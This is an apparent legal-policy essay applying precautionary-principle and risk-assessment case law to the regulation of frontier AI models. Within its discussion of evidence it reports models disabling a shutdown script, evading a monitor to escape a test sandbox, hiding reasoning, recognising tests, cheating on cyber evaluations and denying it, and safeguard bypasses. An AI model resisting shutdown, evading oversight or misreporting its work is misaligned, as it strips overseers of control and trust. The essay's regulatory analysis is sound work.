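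Claims about **loss of control** vary widely in strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. The report, published in February, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety.

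That judgment is ten months old, and the incidents that Ziosi and colleagues describe include models accessing outside databases without permission. The risk that a frontier model may act outside its authority on other people's computers is therefore no longer hypothetical, and a regulator could rely on it in any of these courts, although the amount of harm would still be open to dispute. Experts still disagree about how likely a model is to escape permanently and resist every attempt to stop it, and about whether the behaviour seen so far is an early stage of that. A regulator who cited the recorded incidents as proof of this larger danger would be confusing two different risks.

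### Harms without precedent

Some people who worry most about loss of control would reject any threshold that depends on evidence. If the event they fear has never happened and could happen only once, there will be no record of it until it is too late to act. Such a threshold would then work well for familiar harms and fail for the worst ones. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox* (2006), van Asselt and Vos describe a related difficulty in the Pfizer case, in which authorities accept that science cannot settle an uncertain risk and then turn to science to settle it anyway.

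Courts do not require a regulator to show that anyone has already been harmed. When ministers banned the feed additive virginiamycin, they had no proven case of harm to a patient, but they had a mechanism by which harm could occur. For bacitracin zinc, the antibiotic in *Alpharma*, they also lacked a scientific committee opinion on that product. The court let them rely on research on related antibiotics and treat the class as a whole. The majority in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* likewise accepted that agencies must judge unprecedented changes, sometimes with "little or no evidence at all", though the lead regulations in that case rested on considerably more evidence.

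A regulator may therefore rely on mechanism and analogy, which answers much of the objection. If one model can break into a certain kind of system, officials need not wait for a second model of similar ability to do the same before acting. But they could not ban every large model on that basis, just as the Council did not ban every antibiotic in feed, because the analogy has to rest on the property that makes the product dangerous.

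Only parts of the mechanism for permanent loss of control have evidence behind them. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models disabled a script that would have shut them down during a test, in some runs even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This is roughly comparable to the rat study of virginiamycin, which demonstrated one disputed step in a laboratory. But the researchers could still switch the machines off. To escape control permanently, a model would also have to obtain computing power elsewhere, keep it, and defeat people trying to take it back, and evidence on those steps is much thinner. A government that wants to act on this danger would do best to test these steps separately, under containment, and to base its case on the ones that a model can already perform.

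## What counts as an adequate scientific assessment of the risk

A regulator that shows a plausible danger can still lose its case if the danger hasn't been properly studied or the study doesn't support the restriction. Trade law has worked out this requirement in the most detail, because governments wrote it into the WTO's SPS Agreement.

Under Article 2.2 of the WTO's SPS Agreement, governments must ensure that a health measure "is based on scientific principles and is not maintained without sufficient scientific evidence". The word "maintained" makes this a continuing duty, so a ban can become unlawful if the evidence changes after its adoption. Article 5.1 also requires governments to base the measure on an assessment of the risk to people, animals or plants, in whatever form is "appropriate to the circumstances". A separate exception covers provisional measures, subject to conditions.

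Governments accepted these duties because a sham health rule is hard to expose. WTO staff warn, in a guide reprinted in *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), that an unnecessary health restriction can be "a very effective protectionist device" and is difficult to challenge because of its technical complexity. A trade judge cannot tell from the text of a ban whether it protects consumers or domestic farmers, but can check whether a scientific study supports it.

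The treaty covers food, pests and diseases, so nobody can use it to challenge an order about an AI model. But any judge who reviews such an order will want to know what officials studied before issuing it, and the trade cases are the most useful guide to what counts as studying a risk.

### Hormones in beef

In 1981 the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, restricted the use of hormones on farm animals, and in 1988 it ended the last exceptions, which had allowed some hormones to be used to make cattle grow faster. The ban covered three natural and three synthetic hormones and applied to imported as well as domestic meat, which shut out much American and Canadian beef. The United States and Canada complained to the WTO in 1996 and won before a panel the next year. Europe appealed, and the Appellate Body ruled in January 1998 in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*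 (*EC-Hormones*).

Europe argued that precaution had become a rule of customary international law, and that it allowed governments to be cautious in assessing risks. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" rather than a principle, and Canada called it an emerging principle of law. The Appellate Body thought it "probably imprudent" to settle the question, but held that precaution does not override the duty to assess risks, whatever its legal status. It told panels to remember that "responsible, representative governments commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" when a risk is irreversible. A tribunal may therefore consider precaution when weighing the evidence, but a government cannot substitute precaution for evidence. The treaty has a separate rule for cases where the evidence is insufficient, but Europe had expressly chosen not to rely on it.

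The Appellate Body was more generous about what an assessment may look like. The panel had treated a "potential" for harm as a probability, and in places seemed to require a risk of some minimum size. The Appellate Body found no basis for either in the treaty. An assessment may be qualitative, and it may consider matters that cannot be measured in a laboratory, because the relevant risk is the one in "the real world where people live and work and die". A government may also use an assessment by another government or an international body. It need not prove that its ministers had read the assessment when they adopted the ban, but the assessment, viewed objectively, must reasonably support the measure.

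The assessment also does not have to reflect majority opinion. Governments usually follow mainstream science, the judges said, but they may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially where lives are at stake. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO* (2006) reports that governments and scholars disagreed about whether such opinions should have to meet any conditions. Under the judgment, the dissenting scientists must at least be qualified and have investigated "the particular issue at hand".

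Europe still lost. It relied on studies by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed that the hormones, or the families they belonged to, could cause cancer in general but did not examine what happens to people who eat meat containing the residues. The Appellate Body called the studies relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand". The reports that did deal with residues in meat, including two by the joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies, concluded that using the hormones for growth was safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

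Dr Lucier, one of the panel's own scientific advisers, estimated that eating meat from hormone-treated cattle would cause one case of breast cancer in every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe, out of about 110,000 cases in total. The Appellate Body noted that on this estimate up to 371 people in the EU could get cancer. It still gave the opinion too little weight to save the ban, because Lucier had not based it on any study of residues in meat. The size of the estimate was not the problem, since the judges had already refused to set a minimum level of risk.

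Europe's case on melengestrol acetate (MGA), one of the synthetic hormones, was weaker still. Europe argued that MGA mimics progesterone, so studies of the class of compounds that includes progesterone should count. Nobody had shown how closely the two compounds resemble each other or what MGA residues do to people. The United States and Canada had assessments of MGA but refused to submit them, saying they were proprietary and confidential. The judges found almost no evidence on MGA and upheld the finding that Europe had no risk assessment for it.

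Europe's last argument was that farmers might exceed the permitted doses and inspectors might not catch them. The panel had rejected this as a matter of risk management rather than science. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the treaty never mentions risk management and so gives no reason to exclude a danger that comes from people breaking the rules. The argument still failed for lack of evidence. Europe's best document, a paper from a 1995 conference, set out a theoretical framework for studying misuse but did not study any actual misuse. The judges called it, at best, the beginning of an assessment.

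### Corn in Mexico

Mexico lost a similar case in 2024 under the USMCA, its trade agreement with the United States and Canada. In February 2023 a presidential decree had banned the use of genetically engineered corn in dough and tortillas, and told officials to phase it out gradually in other food and in animal feed. The United States took the dispute to a panel that August.

Mexico said the decree was a precaution to protect native corn varieties, peasant communities, its food heritage and public health. It argued that a country may choose to run no risk with its staple food while scientists still disagree. Its best argument was that Mexicans eat far more corn than Americans do, much of it lightly processed, so a foreign regulator's finding that a variety is safe may not hold for them.

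The USMCA, like the SPS Agreement, lets a government go beyond international standards if it bases its measure on an assessment of the risk. In December 2024 a USMCA panel ruled that Mexico had not done so, and it upheld all seven of the United States' claims. Mexico had gathered scientific literature on genetically engineered crops and the weedkillers used with them, but the panel did not accept this as an assessment of the risk that Mexico's decree addressed.

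Mexico was right that a risk assessment has to match the people exposed. The Appellate Body had objected to Europe's cancer studies on the same ground. But this argument shows only that Mexico could not rely on other countries' conclusions about the corn. To restrict it, Mexico needed its own study of how Mexicans eat it.

Some critics think the panel looked at the wrong thing. *Trade Panel Rules Against Food Sovereignty, Indigenous Rights and Biodiversity* (Treat, 2025) was written for the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American campaign group that had told the panel Mexico was entitled to act on its commitments to Indigenous peoples and biodiversity. Kobayashi, a Japanese legal scholar, notes in a commentary (小林, *メキシコ－遺伝子改変トウモロコシに関する措置*) that the panel refused to apply the agreement's exception for Indigenous rights because it saw a disguised trade restriction, and did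 not decide whether the decree fulfilled Mexico's legal duties to Indigenous peoples. Kobayashi also finds that the panel departed from WTO precedent on how a country's chosen level of protection relates to its risk assessment, which makes future USMCA cases harder to predict. These are fair complaints about what the panel left undecided, but neither critic provides the missing study of health risks.

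Mexico withdrew the measures in February 2025, which the US Trade Representative's office welcomed in *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*. The following month, Mexico amended its constitution to ban planting engineered corn, an issue the panel's ruling on imports had not addressed.

### Overruling the experts

Sometimes a government has a proper assessment but dislikes its conclusion, as when the EU's ministers banned virginiamycin against their scientific committee's advice. Segnana's *Precautionary Principle* notes that they also did not wait for a second group of scientists, which was due to report on antibiotic resistance in mid-1999.

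In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU court allowed ministers to depart from the opinion of their scientific advisers. It reasoned that the advisers have scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, so their opinion cannot bind the ministers who answer for public health. But ministers who set an opinion aside must say which findings they reject and why, and their reasons must be of a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion.

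The Council met this standard partly by using the committee's own work. It accepted much of the committee's account of how resistance might spread, but disagreed about whether the remaining uncertainty was a reason to wait. To support its own conclusion, it could cite reports from other specialist bodies, including the World Health Organization. If the ministers had cited only public worry or a preference for safety, they would not have answered the committee's opinion on scientific grounds.

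A decision made without any expert opinion is harder to defend. In the companion case *Alpharma*, the committee had given no opinion on the product. The court allowed the ban but stressed that officials may withdraw an authorisation without such an opinion only in exceptional cases, according to the case summary on the legal database Lexploria.

A similar dispute could arise over a frontier model. The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the European Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the Union. Suppose the panel examines a model and finds no such risk, but the Commission restricts it anyway. *Pfizer* allows this, but the Commission would have to respond to the panel's tests with other tests or explain why the panel had measured the wrong capability, and a newspaper story about a hacked hospital would not be enough.

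### A system card as a risk assessment

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the results of its capability evaluations and describes the model's safeguards. Outside testers may also have examined the model. In Britain the main one is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release. Together these results are the closest thing most models have to a legal risk assessment. Under *EC-Hormones*, a government may rely on somebody else's assessment, so a regulator could base a restriction on a system card without running its own tests.

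The card must cover the specific model being restricted, though. A study showing that language models in general can help hackers is like Europe's cancer studies, which were true and relevant but not enough to support an order against one model. Results for an earlier version have the same weakness as the MGA argument, because someone still has to show that the two models behave alike, though they may if they come from the same developer.

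Safeguards make it harder to judge whether an assessment matches the risk. Evaluators often test a model with its safeguards switched off to find the limits of what it can do. That is the right test for open weights, because people who download a model can remove its refusals, but it is incomplete for a hosted service, where users meet the safeguards first. The joint expert committee on food additives had the same difficulty when it called the hormones safe provided that farmers followed good practice. A system card that calls a model safe behind its filters is also conditional, and the Appellate Body's ruling on misuse allows a regulator to ask what happens when the filters fail.

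But the regulator must then study the failure. In December 2025 the British government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that testers could get round the safeguards of every system they had examined. It also reported that finding a general-purpose way round them took minutes for one generation of models and several hours for the next, and that protection varied from company to company. An official who cited only the first finding would repeat Europe's mistake. If some companies' safeguards hold up much better than others', the assessment has to cover the safeguards on the model in question.

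An assessment should also evaluate each form of release separately. In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body faulted a Japanese study of fire blight, a plant disease, because it considered all the plants that might carry the disease together and did not separately evaluate the apples American growers wanted to export. The study also considered only the restrictions Japan already had in place. An AI risk assessment that treats "release" as one event has both faults. Trusted access for fifty vetted companies, a public service and a download expose different people to different dangers, and a regulator who wants to forbid one should be able to say what the assessment found about it.

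**Independence** is less of a legal obstacle than one might expect, because no trade ruling requires a neutral body to carry out the assessment. A developer's finding that its own model is dangerous is unusually persuasive, since it goes against the developer's interests. A finding that the model is safe deserves more scepticism. The EU court in *Pfizer* expected scientific advice to be excellent, independent and transparent, and a company's report on its own product is hard to call independent. It may not be transparent either, if the company keeps its test questions and raw results to itself. In the dispute over the hormone MGA, the judges had no evidence to assess because the studies were confidential.

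Safety problems can also interrupt independent testing. In August AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls, and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October. A regulator who needed a new independent test of a model's hacking ability in September might have struggled to get one from AISI, the institute best placed to do it.

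### Tests that the model can see through

*OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. No court that developed the law of risk assessment had to consider this problem, which does not arise when testing a substance such as virginiamycin.

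Evaluators can catch this in two ways, by watching what a model does and by reading the reasoning it writes out while it works. Both are becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee a model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

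A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from the study. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only six-minute problems. Evaluators have less reasoning to read when a model can do this much without visible steps. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, though they could rarely do so over tens of thousands of words.

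In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. No earlier model had reached 15%. Several details limit what this result could show in court. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to take part in 64% of the runs, which the 45% excludes, so it escaped undetected in roughly one run in six. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The experiment is good evidence that this type of monitor is becoming less effective against newer models, but much weaker evidence about what the released product would do unprompted.

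These findings weaken both the tests behind a system card and any promise in it that the developer will catch bad behaviour by monitoring after release.

Cheating also distorts test results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its count of cheating cases as a lower bound because its detector may have missed some. In one test, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

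An evaluation can understate the risk if a model recognises the test and hides a dangerous ability, or overstate it if the model cheats and appears to have an ability it lacks. The second error is easier to correct, because evaluators can check the record of a successful attack to see whether the model found the flaw or copied the answer. They have no comparable way to confirm that a failed attempt reflects the model's full ability. Courts should therefore give more weight to a checked demonstration of a dangerous capability than to a failure to find one. This makes today's evaluations better at supporting a restriction than at clearing a model for release, which is a problem for any licensing scheme that would depend on them for both.

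### Is the science too young?

Developers and safety advocates can both object that evaluations are too immature to carry legal weight. A developer would say that no government should block a product because of a two-year-old benchmark that nobody has tested against real attacks, and a safety advocate would object to approving a model on that basis. Work by AISI gives them some support. *Technical primer* (2026), on monitoring, says that many of the techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May report that drew on 25 expert interviews, says that safety increasingly depends on auditing models for worrying tendencies before deployment, so reliance on these methods is growing while they remain unsettled.

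*EC-Hormones* answers most of the developer's objection. The Appellate Body accepted any systematic, disciplined and objective enquiry as an assessment, and it allowed a government to side with a qualified minority of scientists. It did not require a mature discipline, a numerical result or a consensus. A new test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network, run carefully on the model that the regulator wants to restrict, fits that description better than a decade of established cancer research did for beef. The safety advocate's objection still stands, because *EC-Hormones* concerned governments that wanted to restrict a product and offers little help on how much evidence should be enough to release one.

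The ruling also gives less support to the gravest claims about AI than their supporters might hope. Respected researchers have estimated the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and some of their estimates are very high. The Appellate Body told panels to make allowance for qualified opinion and for irreversible harm, which would help these researchers' case. But Dr Lucier was also qualified and was speaking about cancer, and his estimate of one case in a million women did not rest on research into the specific risk. An estimate based on general reasoning about intelligence, without research on the model in question, has the same gap. Tests of the separate steps towards escape would begin to fill it, even if most experts found the results less alarming than the testers did.

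## Who has to prove what

Evaluations are currently better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe, so a dispute over a release may depend on which of the two somebody has to prove. People who want strict rules for AI often ask legislators to "reverse the burden of proof", so that companies must show safety and officials need not show danger. That phrase runs together three matters that a legal system can settle separately:

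- The burden of proof, in its strict sense, decides who loses if the judge or official is still unsure at the end.
- The evidentiary burden is the duty to produce evidence on a point, and it can pass from one side to the other during a case.
- The default position is what happens to the product while the evidence is incomplete.

Suppose a city suspects that a new paint stripper damages people's lungs. The law might ultimately require the city to prove the danger, but ban sales until the hearing and require the manufacturer to hand over its studies. Each side would carry part of the burden.

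The rule that applies while a question is unresolved often has the largest practical effect. Pfizer would have lost more than three years of virginiamycin sales even if it had won its case. American workers spent most of a decade under the old benzene limit while the agency gathered the evidence the Supreme Court required.

Prior authorisation puts the burden on the company, which must produce the studies and convince the authority before it may sell the product. If it sues over a refusal, the judges will normally ask whether the officials acted lawfully, and the officials do not have to prove that the product is dangerous.

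### Weedkiller in Ariège

In September 2016, 21 people went into shops in Ariège, in south-western France, and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. They belonged to the Voluntary Reapers of GMOs, according to a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, *There are no grounds to question the validity of the regulation* (2019). When prosecutors charged them, they pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle, arguing that they were warning customers about a danger. The criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation complied with the principle.

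The regulation makes the manufacturer do the work of proving safety. Its preamble states the aim that industry "demonstrates" that its products do not harm health. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2019), the manufacturer must submit the full text of its test reports and the past ten years of peer-reviewed research on side effects. One member state assesses the active substance for the whole EU, and the European Food Safety Authority then reaches its own conclusion. Both can set the manufacturer a deadline for supplying more data.

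The Foix court was worried that companies were testing their own products. In *Blaise*, the Court of Justice upheld the regulation and found that this arrangement served precaution, because a manufacturer that must supply the tests gets no presumption that its product is harmless. But officials must also consider the most reliable data available and the latest international research, and may not automatically give the company's studies the most weight. If the company has not shown enough, they must refuse approval, and they do not need their own study to do so. Nor may they accept superficial tests as evidence that a product will not cause cancer after years of use.

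An authority that is unconvinced therefore does not have to prove anything. The weak point is how it checks the evidence it is given. Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, in a 2019 study for members of the European Parliament, found that Germany's risk assessment institute had copied about half of its chapters on published glyphosate research from the manufacturers' dossier. The institute replied that assessors normally adopt passages they agree with. An official reviewing a frontier model from its developer's system card would also be tempted to copy the developer's text, and would have less outside research to compare it with.

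### Cockles and reasonable doubt

A rule that the applicant must prove its case has little effect until someone decides how much proof is enough. The Wadden Sea judgment of 2004 sets one of the highest standards in European law, "no reasonable scientific doubt". Officials must order an assessment unless objective information rules out a significant effect on the protected site. If doubt remains after the assessment, the precautionary principle built into the Habitats Directive bars them from granting the licence, according to a summary on InforMEA, the UN's portal for environmental treaties.

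The fishermen had dredged the Wadden Sea mechanically for many years under annual licences, but the judges treated each new licence as a new project that needed its own assessment. The Dutch government ended mechanical cockle fishing there from 2005 and compensated the fishermen. A Dutch court later applied the same standard to companies that wanted to put Irish mussels and oysters into the Oosterschelde, another protected area. According to a case summary from UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the minister should not have issued the licence because nobody had shown that there would be no significant effects.

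The Habitats Directive formally requires officials to make certain that the site will not be harmed. In practice, the applicant bears the burden of proof, because it gets no licence without a convincing study.

Two features make this strict standard workable. First, the judges required only that no reasonable doubt remain, after Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the court, pointed out that absolute certainty is almost impossible to attain. Second, the directive lets a project that fails the test go ahead for imperative reasons of overriding public interest, if there is no alternative and the state compensates for the damage to nature. A release rule for AI that copied the test without this exception would be stricter than the directive.

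### Taking back an approval

*Artegodan v Commission* (2002) concerned appetite suppressants that doctors had prescribed for obesity for decades. In 2000 the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw authorisations for the drugs, mainly because experts now expected evidence that such drugs worked over the long term. The manufacturers sued and won.

The Court of First Instance annulled the decisions because the Commission lacked the power to make them, but it also considered the burden of proof. A company that applies to sell a medicine must show that the medicine is safe and effective. The company does not have to show this again while the approval lasts, and an authority that wants to withdraw the approval must prove that a legal ground for withdrawal exists.

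The precautionary principle makes that task easier. The authority does not have to settle the scientific question, but it needs solid and convincing evidence that reasonably raises doubts about the drug's safety or effectiveness. The judges found that the Commission had no such evidence. Its experts had changed the criterion for judging the drugs, but there were no new data. The Court of Justice upheld the result in 2003 solely because the Commission lacked the power to act, so the lower court's reasoning on proof has influenced later cases without the higher court's endorsement.

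One of the drugs, amfepramone, left the EU market two decades later. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency recommended withdrawing it after finding that patients were taking it for longer than the permitted three months, despite the risk of heart and lung disease. Officials could not have had this evidence before the drug went on sale, because it came from how people used it.

It makes sense to treat refusal and recall differently, because a refusal stops a company from selling a new product, whereas a recall also affects people who rely on the product and contradicts an earlier official judgment. The pesticide regulation makes a similar distinction. Officials can reopen an approval on mere "indications" of a problem, but to withdraw it they must themselves conclude that the product no longer meets the criteria or find that the company supplied false information.

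American law has a comparable default rule. In formal agency hearings, the side that proposes an order bears the burden of proof unless a statute provides otherwise. The burden therefore falls on a company seeking a licence and on an agency seeking to revoke one. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the Supreme Court held that this is a burden of persuasion, so the proposing side loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

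Because developers keep changing frontier models, it can be unclear whether a decision about one concerns entry or recall. If a company updates a licensed model every few weeks, an official could treat each update as a new product that the company must prove safe, just as the Dutch licences counted as new projects. The company would argue that the model already had approval, so the official must prove it dangerous. A statute should settle this by naming the changes that require a new application, such as a large gain on a hacking evaluation.

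Another solution is to make approvals expire. When a pesticide approval expires, the manufacturer must make its case again, so officials can reconsider an old product without first proving that it is harmful. AI licences could last six months or a year, and a developer that could no longer defend its model with current tests would lose the right to offer it.

### Burdens without a licence

Courts have had to decide whether the precautionary principle shifts the burden by itself, without a licensing statute, and they have given different answers.

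In the Telstra case about the phone mast, Chief Judge Brian Preston took a middle position. Once a case meets his two conditions of a threat and scientific uncertainty, officials must assume that the threat is real unless the developer shows that it does not exist or is negligible. The developer need not prove that the whole project deserves approval, and officials can still approve it after weighing the assumed threat against the project's benefits. Telstra's mast did not meet the first condition, so Preston did not have to apply this rule.

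India's Supreme Court went further in *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996), a case about hundreds of tanneries in Tamil Nadu that were discharging untreated waste into the land and rivers. Justice Kuldip Singh wrote that the "onus of proof" is on the developer or industrialist to show that the activity is environmentally benign. But the court had a study showing that the waste had ruined some 35,000 hectares of farmland, so the tanneries would have lost even if the burden had been on their opponents. The burden could have mattered more in a 2000 challenge to the Sardar Sarovar dam, but the majority limited the reversal to activities such as polluting industries whose effects are unknown, and thought the effects of large dams were well enough understood.

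In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof. Argentina argued that Uruguay had to prove that a large pulp mill on their shared river was harmless. The judges held that a precautionary approach might help them interpret the two countries' river treaty, but that Argentina still had to prove the damage it alleged. Uruguay had to cooperate by providing evidence. Argentina failed to show that the mill had polluted the river in breach of the treaty, and won only on its claim that Uruguay had not properly notified it before authorising the mill.

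WTO law also requires the complaining government to make its case first. In the beef hormones case, the panel put the burden of proof on Europe, but the Appellate Body corrected this. It held that the United States and Canada first had to make a plausible case that the ban broke the treaty, and only then did Europe have to answer it. Governments may adopt provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, but who must prove that it is insufficient is a separate dispute.

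*Pulp Mills* and the hormones case apply nearly the same rule, under which the complainant must make its case first. Argentina wanted to stop a mill from operating, and the mill kept running while Argentina tried to prove harm. The United States wanted to end a restriction on beef, and the restriction stayed in place while it made its case. The rule therefore favours the existing situation, whether that is a release or a ban. If officials have blocked a model and the developer sues, even an ordinary burden of proof favours the officials.

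### How proposals for AI divide the burden

Legislators have divided the three burdens in several ways, and the differences matter more than the labels on the bills.

| Law or proposal | Who produces the evidence | Who must convince whom | The model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, though the Commission can run its own evaluations | The Commission must justify a restriction | Stays on sale |
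| OpenAI's proposed federal framework | The government's evaluators | Nobody, since the evaluators cannot block a release | Can go on sale once a deadline passes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | The developer, through a federal evaluation programme | The developer must meet the bill's safety criteria | Stays off sale |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Independent verification organisations | The developer must obtain approval | Stays off sale |

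The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the weakness of the OpenAI proposal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each model before release, but a developer could release it anyway if the centre missed its deadline. The rule would therefore guarantee an evaluation only if the centre had the staff and tools to finish on time. Under licensing, an understaffed regulator instead delays every model, including the safe ones. The default therefore determines whether the public or the developers bear the consequences when the government is short of staff.

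Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a Senate bill in September 2025 that would require developers to join an evaluation programme. It would keep a model off the market until it met the criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). In September 2026, senators discussed a milder option, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That would shift the burden of proof to developers. They would have to prove that they had been careful, which is easier than proving that their models are safe.

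The licensing system that Hashim and colleagues describe in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act shifts the burden of proof to the developer the most. If the reviewers are still unsure, the developer can't release the model, and a pesticide manufacturer is in the same position under *Blaise*. The bill's use of outside testers would address the French campaigners' complaint that companies examine their own products, but only if the testers didn't depend on the developer for their next contract.

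An approval requirement can place a heavy or light burden on a developer, depending on what the developer must show. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, a developer's safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed the catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). A developer could meet that standard while admitting that some danger remained, but under the Wadden Sea standard, an admission of real danger would lead to rejection.

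The default position can also shift without a statute, as it did when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials had no legal duty to show that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI had no published standard to meet.

### How a safety case works

A developer that has to persuade a regulator needs more than test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, not the inspector, has to identify the hazards and explain why its controls are sufficient.

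The argument divides one main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For a frontier model, the main claim might be that offering it as a hosted service will not give criminals significant new help in breaking into hospitals' computers. The developer could support this with three narrower claims: the safeguards refuse most such requests, monitoring catches most of the users who get past them, and staff can close those accounts before an attack is complete. Test results would support the first claim, trial runs with staff posing as criminals would support the second, and response times from past incidents would support the third. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately and see how much of the argument depends on it.

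*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to defend, but developers become less able to claim it as their models improve. Once a model can break into a hospital's network, the developer has to rely on safeguards and on the model's behaviour, where testing is weaker.

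Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was a "lamentable job" that had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with over thirty years of service must be safe, and looked for evidence to confirm that. A developer that wants to sell a model has a similar incentive to look for evidence that the model is safe, so reviewers need the time and skill to look for evidence against it.

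### The bypass nobody has found

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to prove that its safeguards have no general bypass, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden request. The developer hires testers, whose 300 separate attempts to get past the safeguards all fail.

Let p be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and p is the same each time, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 attempts all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%. If 30,000 all fail, it can say that p is below one in 10,000.

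A regulator can use that result, but it does not show that the chance of success is zero. If users make a million similar attempts in a year, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 100 successes. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number is below one, the developer would need three million failed attempts in testing. To show with the same confidence that the chance of even one success that year is below 5%, it would need about 58 million.

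The calculation also wrongly assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers. Attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach, so their attempts are not independent. They look for requests that the testers did not think of. When one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it, and p can rise from near zero to near one within hours. The regulator asked whether any successful method exists, but the bound only describes how often a certain kind of attempt succeeds, and no number of failed searches can prove that no successful method exists.

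Anthropic's experience with one of its defences shows the difference. Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a general bypass. The company then invited the public to attack a revised version, which refused far fewer harmless requests. In about 3,700 hours of attempts, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a general bypass. The earlier result had not ruled this out because, by the same arithmetic, finding no general bypass in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of one every 1,000 hours, or three or four in the time the public spent. The comparison is inexact because the company had revised the system, but developers often release a different system from the one they tested.

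A regulator that required proof that no bypass exists would therefore never approve a model whose safety depended on its safeguards. The "no reasonable scientific doubt" standard would probably rule out such a model too, because AISI has got round every system's safeguards, which is a reason for doubt. Only a developer arguing that its model lacked the dangerous ability could hope to pass.

A fair rule would set requirements that testing can verify. It could require that skilled attackers fail to find a general bypass within a stated number of hours, and that the developer detect any successful bypass within a day and fix it within a week. The regulator would set those figures according to the harm a bypass could cause, and the developer would have to show that it met them. These requirements would still be demanding, but a company could know in advance whether it had met them.

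### Which side should carry it

The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that they hold the evidence. They know how they trained the model, have tested it for months and can examine versions without safeguards. An extra test also costs them much less than it costs an agency starting from nothing. Bearing the burden gives developers a reason to look for problems, which they have a reason to avoid finding when the regulator must prove danger.

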